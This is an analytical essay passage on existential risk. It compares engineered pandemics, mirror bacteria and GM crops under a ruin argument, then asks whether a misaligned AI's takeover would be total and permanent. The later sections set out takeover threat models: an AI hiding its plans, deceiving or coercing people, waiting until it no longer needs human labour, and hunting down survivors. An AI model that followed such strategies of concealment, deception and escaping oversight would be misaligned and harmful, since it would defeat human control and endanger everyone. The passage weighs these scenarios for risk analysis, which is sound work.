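No pandemic has infected everybody, and the last few people are the hardest to infect. Some live on remote islands or in places that outsiders rarely visit, and others are at sea or at research stations in Antarctica. A few people may also have a rare genetic resistance. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that an engineered disease could cause a global catastrophe but doubts that it would cause extinction.

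People also change their behaviour once they know about the danger. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there died of the flu. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the authorities let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the population died. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 within weeks. As more people die or hide, infectious people meet fewer others, and the disease may die out before it reaches everyone.

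Suppose there are 100 isolated communities, each large enough to persist and each with a 5% chance of keeping the disease out. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. With 200 communities, it is about 0.004%. But if they all depend on the same thing, such as hearing about the disease in time, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the probability that they all fail is 95%, however many there are.

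The historical record mostly supports the idea that some people always survive:

- The 1918 flu killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population.
- The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europeans, and more than half in some places.
- Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports.
- Among individual peoples in North America, the Massachusett lost 86%, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%.

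The American cases are the most worrying because several new diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to any of them. Colonists were also seizing land and fighting wars, which made recovery harder. Even so, Abenaki people are alive today. If a disease killed 98% of people worldwide, 160 million would be left.

Disease contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008. The most destructive example is chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In 2019, scientists led by Ben Scheele linked it to declines in about 500 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct, though other researchers questioned how strong the evidence was for many of them. Because the fungus can survive in water and some amphibians carry it without dying, it can keep infecting a vulnerable species even when hardly any of that species remain.

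Among mammals, Thorstad counts only one confirmed extinction from disease, a rat found only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. People, by contrast, live on every continent and can work out what is killing them. But the amphibians show that a disease does not always die out when its victims become scarce.

### Fast, silent and saturating diseases

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for RAND by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), examines three kinds of disease that could defeat existing defences. A fast one spreads between people before anyone can make a vaccine. A silent one infects much of the population before anyone is visibly ill. A saturating one multiplies and persists in the environment, so people can catch it without meeting anyone. Each would undermine a different reason for believing that some people will always survive.

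A fast disease is the least likely of the three to kill everyone directly, because people would notice it and hide. Its indirect effects might be worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario from other researchers in which law enforcement and the supply of food, water and power break down. This breakdown could kill many people who never caught the disease, though it would harm a fishing village less than a large city.

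Several diseases at once could kill people who would have survived any one of them. If three diseases each spared 1% of people, and surviving one made no difference to anyone's chances with the others, only about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would survive all three. But survival would not be independent. A community that had closed its borders might escape all three diseases for the same reason, so the number of survivors could be higher.

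Silent spread is a more serious problem for isolated communities, because they might close their borders too late. A deadly infection can stay hidden for a long time. HIV spread unrecognized for at least two decades before doctors in Los Angeles noticed an unusual cluster of illness in 1981. But HIV spreads slowly and has infected only a small share of humanity. Patel and colleagues are unsure whether a disease could spread very fast for months without causing symptoms, though they know of no reason it would be impossible.

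An organism that saturated the environment would undermine isolation as a defense. It might also persist after killing most people, so that survivors could never safely return to their farms. RAND describes this scenario as a threat to animals and plants as well as people, so survivors might be unable to grow food even if they avoided infection.

The strongest candidate for such an organism is a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to stop these bacteria, and that the microbes that normally eat bacteria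 would not eat them. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that an accompanying 300-page technical report found that the bacteria could spread around the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable species extinct. Closing an island's ports would not protect it if the bacteria could arrive without a human carrier.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody has tested these claims. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could make one, and reports that the 38 scientists behind the warning concluded that nobody should try. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, who gave up the project. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* stresses that the warning is narrow, covering bacteria that feed on organic matter but not mirror viruses, which could not reproduce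 in ordinary cells. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, scientists also arranged meetings to scrutinize the findings, including one at the National University of Singapore. The warning is still only a prediction about an organism that does not exist, which puts its supporters in much the same position as people who fear AGI.

### What protection would cost

Patel and colleagues ask whether the United States could keep essential services running through each kind of disease, using equipment rather than drugs. They estimate that about 16 million Americans do work that the country cannot survive without, such as running power stations and delivering food. They also roughly estimate the cost for the first two scenarios.

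| Kind of disease | Proposed defence | Cost or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A reusable respirator for each vital worker, and 10 million air filters for their workplaces | $1.8 billion to prepare within a year, or $900 million over three to five years |
| Silent | The same equipment, and a system that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater | About $260 million a year on top |
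| Saturating | Sealed shelters with filtered air, and suits that cover the whole body | Build and test prototypes |

The larger figure for a fast disease is about $5 per American. That is very cheap, although it leaves out the cost of storing the equipment and replacing it when it expires. The United States does not seem to have bought the equipment yet. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) finds that vital workers would need far more good respirators than the country has stockpiled.

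The RAND researchers deliberately assumed diseases that kill everyone who catches them, though they are not confident that such diseases are biologically possible. They also deliberately assumed a good response, in which the public obeys every instruction, no worker stays home out of fear, and everyone can get a vaccine 130 days after the first death is detected. Their target is to keep at least half of the vital workers well, a figure they call arbitrary.

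Protecting even half of the vital workers would greatly improve the odds of recovery. That is 8 million people, far more than any estimate of a minimum viable population, and they would include the engineers and farmers everyone else would need. Protective equipment can therefore reduce both the number of deaths and *q*, the chance that the harm is permanent. A country can also buy respirators without controlling what anyone else does, whereas the proliferation argument assumes that nobody has a defence like this against a misaligned AGI.

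The shelters are the weak point. Surviving in one for four months until a vaccine arrived would be hard, and a saturating organism might never go away. People would then have to live and grow food behind filters indefinitely, or find a way to make the outside safe again. RAND recommends beginning with prototypes and basic questions, which suggests that no one is close to knowing whether that would work.

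### Estimates that differ by a factor of thousands

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic over the next century at 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the pandemic risk in several ways. They cite an informal survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate for extinction from this cause by 2100 was 2%. They also built simple models, which gave much lower results.

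One model estimates that accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses have between a 0.016% and 0.8% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It assumes that 1 in 10,000 of those pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. Another model extrapolates from past terrorist attacks, most of which killed few people while a handful killed many. It estimates that an attack has a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion people, and assumes that one in ten attacks of that size would eventually lead to extinction.

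The one-in-ten assumption is a value for *q*, as high as the pessimist's figure for nuclear war. The result is therefore low because such attacks are rare in the model, not because of optimism about recovery.

A 2022 forecasting tournament collected estimates from biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the two groups' median estimates were 100 times apart.

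| Source of the estimate | Chance of the worst outcome this century |
|---|---|
| Ord (existential catastrophe) | 3.3% |
| Survey at the 2008 conference (extinction) | 2% |
| Experts in the tournament (extinction) | 1% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (extinction) | 0.01% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models | 0.00016% to 0.014% |

Some of the gap exists because Ord answers a different question, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. That cannot explain a difference of more than 20,000 times between the top and bottom of the table. The experts were also an unusual group of only 14. Eight were graduate students, and the organizers had recruited some participants because they studied existential risk.

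Thorstad thinks Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of permanent catastrophe is far too high and that Ord gives hardly any argument for it. Ord lists laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the falling cost of biotechnology, but Thorstad replies that sceptics already know all this. A thousand-page assessment commissioned by the American government covered accidents with modified viruses, and the highest death toll it modelled was 80 million. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists, yet an expert Thorstad quotes doubts that it produced a weapon that could have changed the outcome of even one battle. To justify his estimate, Ord would have to show that someone could make a much worse disease and would want to release it.

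Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known example of a group that might want to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons for that purpose. Thorstad says this is false, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says the cult planned to spare its own few thousand members. The difference matters because anyone who hopes to survive has a reason to want a disease they can keep out or cure.

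A commenter on Thorstad's essay raised two objections that seem strong. Thorstad had argued that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe from 10,000 repetitions of the COVID-19 pandemic. The commenter replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of which would be far more lethal than COVID-19. The commenter also pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that there cannot yet be evidence about what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. We can learn little about that from the Soviet programme's failures. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so advances in biology do not automatically increase the danger.

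Both sides are partly right. Thorstad shows that Ord has not justified his estimate of 1 in 30, but that doesn't show the risk is tiny. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced weapons within many people's reach. A reasonable person could accept almost any estimate in the table.

### Whether AGI is alone

AGI is probably not the only technology that meets the criterion. An organism that spread everywhere and killed people, crops and livestock would do harm as permanent as any a misaligned AGI could do. Defenders of the criterion could object that mirror bacteria are hypothetical, while AI companies are already trying to build AGI. But that is a difference in timing, and as with the bomb, the fair comparison is between future organisms and future AI systems.

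The claim is even harder to maintain for people who rely on Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, only three times his figure for engineered pandemics. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters about pandemics can more easily treat AI as a special case, but because of the probabilities rather than the kind of harm.

The proliferation argument applies to a pathogen only if it is also easy to copy. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed practitioners who said that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a researcher who thinks that getting one clear answer from an AI is very different from searching for scattered pieces of information. If AI does make the work much easier,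 dangerous biology might spread to careless or malicious people much as AGI might.

Engineered pandemics still differ from AGI in ways that affect what people should do. A disease cannot search for the people it has missed, but a hostile AI might, a possibility RAND considers in a separate study of AI and extinction. Whoever first made a mirror bacterium also could not use it to stop others from making one, so it would not enable a pivotal act. And hardly anyone has much to gain from making one. Scientists who had been working towards mirror cells could stop without forgoing a fortune or losing a war, so an agreement to abstain has a better chance than it would with AGI.

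Suppose, though, that a laboratory were about to release mirror bacteria, that the evidence showed they would very probably kill everyone, and that the government refused to intervene. Many people who reject preventive war over the atomic bomb would accept using force to stop the release. That judgment supports the view that a permanent and total loss can justify coercion when it is likely and imminent. The same reasoning would apply to a biology laboratory or an AI company, and anyone proposing force against either would need much better evidence than now exists about mirror bacteria.

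## Genetically modified crops and the ruin argument

Farmers have grown genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species, on a large scale since 1996. In 2014, the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors called for severe limits on these crops, arguing that a mistake might spread around the world and be impossible to reverse. Their argument is the closest precedent for judging a technology by whether its harm could be permanent, and there are now thirty years of harvests to compare it with.

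### Which harms count as ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a narrow version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before scientists have proved that it will happen. They apply it only to ruin, an irreversible loss that spreads through a whole system. This limit is their response to critics who complain that the principle forbids almost everything, since nothing is perfectly safe. A gambler who loses his entire fortune is ruined because he can't return to the table. When harm stays local, they think people should weigh it against the benefits as usual and learn from their mistakes.

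| Technology | What Taleb and colleagues recommend | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in small quantities | Weigh costs and benefits | Accidents are local and well studied |
| Nuclear power in large quantities | Apply the precautionary principle | There may be an unseen systemic risk |
| Vaccines | Weigh costs and benefits | No systemic risk |
| GM crops | Severe limits | They spread, and nobody could recall them |

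For a technology that risks ruin, developers would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. This is a demanding burden of proof, but Taleb and colleagues do not claim that one group may attack another to enforce it.

### How small risks add up

Someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin once, on the grounds that it is tiny, has the same reason to accept it again. Taleb and colleagues point out that a person who keeps doing this will eventually be ruined. They make the point in words and a graph, but the formula is simple. If each exposure has the same probability of ruin *p*, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin somewhere in *n* exposures is:

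**1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>**

Suppose *p*, the chance of ruin from each exposure, is 0.1%. The chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is 63%. After 10,000 exposures, the chance of ruin is 99.995%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

This depends on *p* staying the same. If people learn from experience, the risk may fall, and how fast it falls matters a great deal.

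| Risk at each exposure | Chance of ruin in 1,000 exposures | Chance of ruin in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 63% | Certain |
| 0.1%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on | 0.75% | Certain, but even odds take over 10<sup>300</sup> exposures |
| 0.1%, then half the previous risk each time | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Always zero | 0% | 0% |

Ruin is certain in the long run only if the separate risks add up to infinity. Even then, it can be too far off to matter. At a constant risk of one in a trillion per year, the chance of ruin would take about 700 billion years to reach 50%, and the Earth will probably be habitable for only another billion years or so.

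Repetition alone therefore doesn't show that no benefit could ever justify the risk. For that, Taleb and colleagues rely on the premise that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm, and any chance of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite. The criterion doesn't need this premise, and its defenders would do well to avoid it. If ruin is infinitely bad, a 0.1% chance of it has the same expected harm as a 50% chance, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer option.

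The point about repetition is more useful to defenders, because the proliferation argument depends on a similar idea, that each careless builder of AGI is another exposure to the risk. If each had a 5% chance of causing permanent catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 20 builders would cause it is about 64%. Engels and colleagues calculated their half-life for human control in the same way. But this method assumes that the risks are independent and constant, which is false if builders copy one another's designs or learn from one another's failures.

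### Whether GM crops could cause ruin

Taleb and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that the harm from GM crops would be systemic. The crops can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the new genes from the old. They are also widely grown and eaten. By 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and maize is an ingredient in many processed foods. Traditional breeders, by contrast, made small changes in one place over many generations, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it could spread.

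That description makes traditional breeding look better than it is. Since the 1930s, breeders have also used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and have released more than 3,000 varieties this way, including some popular red grapefruit. Genes also move between species without human help. In 2015, scientists reported that cultivated sweet potatoes carry genes that bacteria inserted into their ancestors. Taleb and colleagues anticipate such examples and reply that natural transfers had to survive a long period of selection. Their reply works for sweet potatoes but not for the grapefruit. The Irish potato famine, which they use to illustrate the danger of planting a single crop over large areas, happened with ordinary potatoes.

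The ruin argument is correct that modified genes escape. In 2003, a herbicide-resistant grass intended for golf courses spread from test fields in Oregon, and it still grows wild there. The spread may well be irreversible, but so far it is a nuisance for farmers and land managers. To cause ruin, a modified plant would have to outcompete wild plants across the world or poison people on a huge scale before anyone noticed. In one British experiment, ecologists sowed modified and ordinary versions of four crops in 12 natural habitats and watched them for ten years. The modified plants were no more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones. But their new traits were not designed to help them in the wild, so the result may not hold for traits like drought resistance.

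In 2016, a US National Academies committee reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The committee compared rates of cancer, diabetes and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with rates in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. It found no pattern of harm. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, but said that long-term changes are hard to assess. The committee recommended testing new varieties according to how novel their traits are, whatever method produced them. This conflicts with Taleb and colleagues' view that genetic engineering is dangerous as a method.

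Later evidence has been similar. European researchers fed herbicide-tolerant maize to rats for two years and reported in 2019 that they found no harmful effects. Farmers now plant GM crops on roughly 200 million hectares. Weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers use with these crops, and several insect pests can now eat plants modified to kill them. These problems are expensive, but farmers can respond by changing what they spray and plant.

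Taleb and colleagues would not expect a biologist to settle the matter. They compare it to roulette, where a gambler who wants to know the odds should ask a probabilist, not the carpenter who built the wheel. But the probabilist can calculate those odds only because the number of slots is known. For GM crops, a probabilist can work out what follows if *p* is 0.1%, but it takes biology to find out whether *p* is 0.1%, one in a trillion or zero.

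### What thirty safe harvests show

Taleb and colleagues compare people who cite a good safety record to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the last shot didn't kill anyone. The strength of this comparison depends on what counts as an exposure. If each growing season counts as one, there have been about 30. That many safe seasons would be surprising only if the risk were above about 10% per season. At a risk of 0.1% per season, the chance of seeing no disaster would have been 97%.

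If each hectare planted in each season counts as a separate trial, there have been billions of trials, and the record rules out all but minuscule risks. But hectares of the same crop are not independent, since a hidden flaw in one variety would be present in every field where it grows. The number of independent trials lies somewhere between one per variety and one per hectare per season, and nobody has a principled way to determine it.

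A safe record can still be evidence against a risk of ruin. Suppose someone starts out 99% confident that GM crops carry no such risk, and thinks there is a 1% chance that each exposure carries a risk of 0.1%. On those beliefs, the chance of ruin can never exceed 1%, however many exposures there are, because repeated exposure increases the total risk only if each exposure carries some. After 1,000 safe exposures, the person should lower the 1% estimate to about 0.4%.

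Smaller harms are also informative, because a crop capable of wrecking the world's food supply would probably damage one region or make some people ill first. Farmers and doctors have had thirty years to notice such harms. This evidence is weaker for a flaw that takes several generations to appear, and it would be worth very little for a technology whose first serious failure was irrecoverable.

Taleb and colleagues are less strict about nature's safety record. They say natural variation poses practically no risk of ruin, because the Earth has survived trillions of variations and "otherwise we would not be here". This reasoning has the same gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument about colliders, because only survivors can observe the record.

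### Catastrophes on both sides

The philosopher Neil Manson made a more general objection in 1999, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes the version he published in 2002. Manson divides any precautionary principle into a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge and a remedy. In what he calls the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the standard of knowledge is the lowest possible, so the remedy is required whenever an activity could cause a catastrophe. Manson objects that the remedy could also cause one.

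Manson models his argument on a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring an eternal loss. But there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, in which case the same reasoning supports unbelief. Similarly, a ban on genetically modified crops might lead to a famine, the famine to a war between nuclear powers, and the war to the end of civilization. That story is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible. If ruin is infinitely bad, planting the crops and banning them both carry infinite expected harm, so the principle rules out both.

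Taleb and colleagues see part of this problem. They warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and that even when the threat is real, an intervention to prevent it may create new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the source of the danger. A company that decided not to build AGI would be following their advice. But their argument, the closest precedent for the criterion, counts against the pivotal act of building a powerful AGI to stop everyone else, because that would add the kind of untested, worldwide intervention they call unjustified and dangerous.

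### Deciding which possibilities are realistic

The usual answer to Manson is to ignore possibilities that are too far-fetched. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal, which starts from the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks people should follow the rule if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would give up, and face an outcome they could not accept. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

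Gardiner thought in 2006 that one could reasonably argue that GM crops met his conditions. Sunstein replies that the example now looks "badly out of date". He also doubts that people can usually disregard what they give up. Golden rice, modified to supply vitamin A, might prevent blindness and death among poor children, yet in 2024 a Philippine court revoked its permit over doubts about its safety. And if a society spent heavily to prevent every catastrophe of unknown probability, it might have nothing left for serious harms that were 90% likely.

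Sunstein would follow maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't require giving up a great deal. AGI fits the first condition better than the second. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy would have to agree. Still, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

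This still leaves open how realistic a threat has to be. In an earlier Cato Institute essay, *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein took the precautionary principle to require only minimal scientific plausibility. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version that requires "a scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell point out that the requirement can also be too strict, because a principle for dealing with scientific uncertainty is useless if it applies only once scientists are sure. Sunstein also notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability, which is supposed to be unknown.

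A numerical cut-off also allows small risks to add up. If people ignore every risk below one in 5,000, they will ignore a risk of one in 10,000 each time it comes up, and after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that without any exemption for small risks, the slightest increase in the chance of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. The paper also proves that both exemptions it considers break conditions that a good rule should meet. Applying the cut-off to the combined risk from a series of exposures would help, but someone would still have to decide where the series ends.

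Asking for a mechanism seems more promising than choosing a number, because other people can check a mechanism. There was a proposed mechanism for igniting the atmosphere, and it was a good reason for caution until the physicists did their calculation. There are also specific reasons to think that immune systems would miss mirror bacteria. For GM crops, Taleb and colleagues explain how the genes could spread but not how the spread would end in ruin. Without some such standard, the criterion would rule out GM crops along with mirror bacteria, and it would be hard to explain why it didn't rule out the grapefruit too. Its defenders also have to apply the same standard to their remedy, by asking how it could lead to catastrophe. A war between nuclear powers over AGI is a much more realistic way for that to happen than a war over a ban on modified maize.

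## Whether losing control to a misaligned AI would be total and permanent

If people should act only on catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, defenders of the criterion can offer one for AGI. A misaligned AI that treated people as an obstacle could search for survivors and stop them from reopening a power station. Bombs and viruses can do neither, so the usual reasons for expecting recovery might not apply to such an AI.

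Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that even the worst climate change, engineered pandemic or nuclear war would leave "islands of civilization" that could rebuild, whereas a superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave no survivors ("My techno-optimism", 2023). FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023) quotes him as saying that even Mars "may not be safe".

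Buterin is probably too confident about pandemics, given what some scientists fear from mirror bacteria. But he is right that hopes of recovering from a nuclear war depend heavily on places like New Zealand keeping their engineers and institutions. An adversary could attack those places first, or wait and attack whichever one began to rebuild.

An adversary could also keep searching for hidden communities, whereas a disease might die out before it reached the last village. Suppose 100 communities are in hiding and each has a 95% chance of escaping notice in any given year. The chance that at least one is still hidden is 45% after a century and about 0.4% after two centuries.

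### Why an AI might not leave people alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain what could motivate such an AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials, and people use both. People might also try to switch the AI off or build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, though not out of hatred.

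Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, but they think its interest in power would depend on its objectives and the constraints on it. A capable AI would therefore not necessarily seek power or resist people who tried to intervene.

Even an AI that sought power might ignore most people. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting competition, raised this possibility. Hadshar, who summarizes their arguments about AI, quotes one team's point that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another team compared remote villagers to raccoons, which pose so little threat that people have no reason to exterminate them.

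Other forecasters answered that an AI could kill people it had no interest in. It might reduce the oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. These examples are speculative, but either change would reach people in the Sahara without the AI having to search for them.

The comparison with raccoons also implies a great loss of control, because raccoons survive alongside people but have no say in what people build. Villagers whom an AI left alone would avoid extinction, but they could never rebuild a civilization if the AI prevented it.

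### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, studied with an engineer and a mathematician whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes the study, which RAND published in May 2025. The three hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

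| Route | What the researchers concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Extinction is unlikely even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | The warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Pathogens | Extinction is plausible if an AI used a combination of diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | The AI would have to organize production on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring |

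The researchers also think that burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but possible. That is a weaker result than the hypothesis, since his team did describe two routes by which an AI might succeed. He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things, and the attempt would fail without any one of them:

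- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after society collapsed, because it would have to finish the job without human support

He considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and they have seen some systems scheme and deceive.

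Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that an AI must aim at extinction to cause it. People have driven many species extinct by clearing land for farms, without meaning to. But most of those species lived in small areas. Humans live on every continent, so an AI would have to change the whole planet to wipe them out as a side effect.

Vermeer's critics also object that an AI need not limit itself to three dangers that people already understand. This is a reasonable argument against treating his list as complete, especially if the AI is far more capable than the researchers, but it is not evidence that a fourth route exists. If someone answers every practical difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would find a way, others cannot test that claim.

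Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development. He thinks it would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, which he believes they should not give up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for new diseases and fund AI safety research.

These precautions seem sensible, and most of them would also protect people from one another. But his case against a shutdown does not follow from his findings about extinction. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how probable the catastrophe is, and his team was sceptical of putting a number on that. It also depends on outcomes the team left out, such as people surviving but permanently losing control of the future.

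### Taking control without killing everyone

Conquerors rarely kill a whole population, because most people give up long before that. In May 1940, German bombers killed more than 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The bombing had killed only about one in every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that could threaten cities, shut off electricity or deceive governments might gain control with far less force than it would need to kill everyone.

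RAND's critics add that once an AI had lasting control, extinction would eventually follow. The AI could use any method, over centuries if necessary, and could order some people to help it against others. It would no longer have to hide a plot or overcome armies. The difficulty of killing eight billion free people in a single campaign would then be largely irrelevant.

This argument assumes that people would never regain control. Suppose that in each year of its rule the AI has a probability *e* of ending humanity, and people have a probability *c* of overthrowing it. If the yearly chances stay constant, the probability that extinction comes first is:

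**e / (e + c)**

If *e* is 0.1% and *c* is 0.4%, extinction comes first one time in five. If *c* is zero, extinction is certain in the long run, as long as the AI continues to have some chance of causing it. If the AI wanted people alive, that chance might be zero. But a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so defenders of the criterion don't have to show that extinction would follow, but they do have to show that *c* is close to zero.

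The Netherlands regained its independence from Germany after five years, mainly because foreign armies drove the Germans out. If an AI controlled every country, nobody outside would be left to help, so the Dutch case is not much help in judging whether people could regain control. But an AI that controlled only some countries, or that faced other AI systems of similar strength, could lose a war as Germany did.

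In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that people argue about AI risk largely because they disagree on questions like whether a loss of control would be total and permanent. The researchers used several AI models to extract the premises behind opinions guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

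LeCun expects defences to keep improving along with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, personal AI assistants could filter out persuasive messages from hostile systems, much as email programs filter spam. He also thinks that breakthroughs will spread quickly, so no single group will keep a decisive advantage. The proliferation argument is that this spread is itself a reason for alarm. LeCun's view requires some AI systems to keep protecting people when others turn hostile, which is less likely if all of them share the same flaw.

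Yampolskiy argues that permanent AI safety is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to keep enormously complex software free of serious errors for a century or more, even as it modified itself, and a single failure could be final. His argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety forever. It also counts partly against permanent AI rule, since an AI would also have to avoid serious errors to keep control forever. But one error in the software might be enough to end human control, whereas people under AI rule would have to notice the AI's error and still have the means to exploit it.

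### An AI that still needs people

An AI runs on chips and electricity, which depend on people to mine copper, repair power lines and replace broken equipment. If an AI killed most of these people tomorrow, its data centres would stop working, probably within weeks. This dependence is the best reason to think that a near-term AI could cause a disaster but not make it total and permanent, and it is why RAND's researchers included the ability to operate without people.

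An AI's dependence on people may only delay a takeover, because the AI could wait until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in their book with a fictional scenario, which is not a forecast. An AI called Sable escapes from its developers and releases an engineered disease, and people then give it computing power so that it can find treatments. Sable keeps civilization running while it still needs human labour, and dispenses with people once machines can do their work.

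Waiting is risky for an AI because people might discover its plan. If they had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, the AI would have only a 12% chance of staying undetected for 20 years. Its chance would be much better if people were already building automated mines and factories for their own reasons, since it could then wait without doing anything suspicious. People's choices about what to automate therefore partly determine whether an AI's dependence on them protects them.

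Another objection is that intelligence alone does not give an AI power over the world. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as one of several conditions for a takeover, along with autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic skill and weak safeguards. An AI confined to answering questions would not meet most of these conditions. Some of the tournament's forecasters pointed out that designing a new weapon takes laboratory work as well as thought, and that several heavily armed countries would fight back.

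But companies have strong reasons to remove those limits, because an AI that can use computers, spend money and run equipment is worth more than one that can only talk. An AI might also get people to do what it could not do itself, by paying or deceiving them. The objection is a good argument for restricting what AI systems can reach, but it gives less reason to expect that people will do so.

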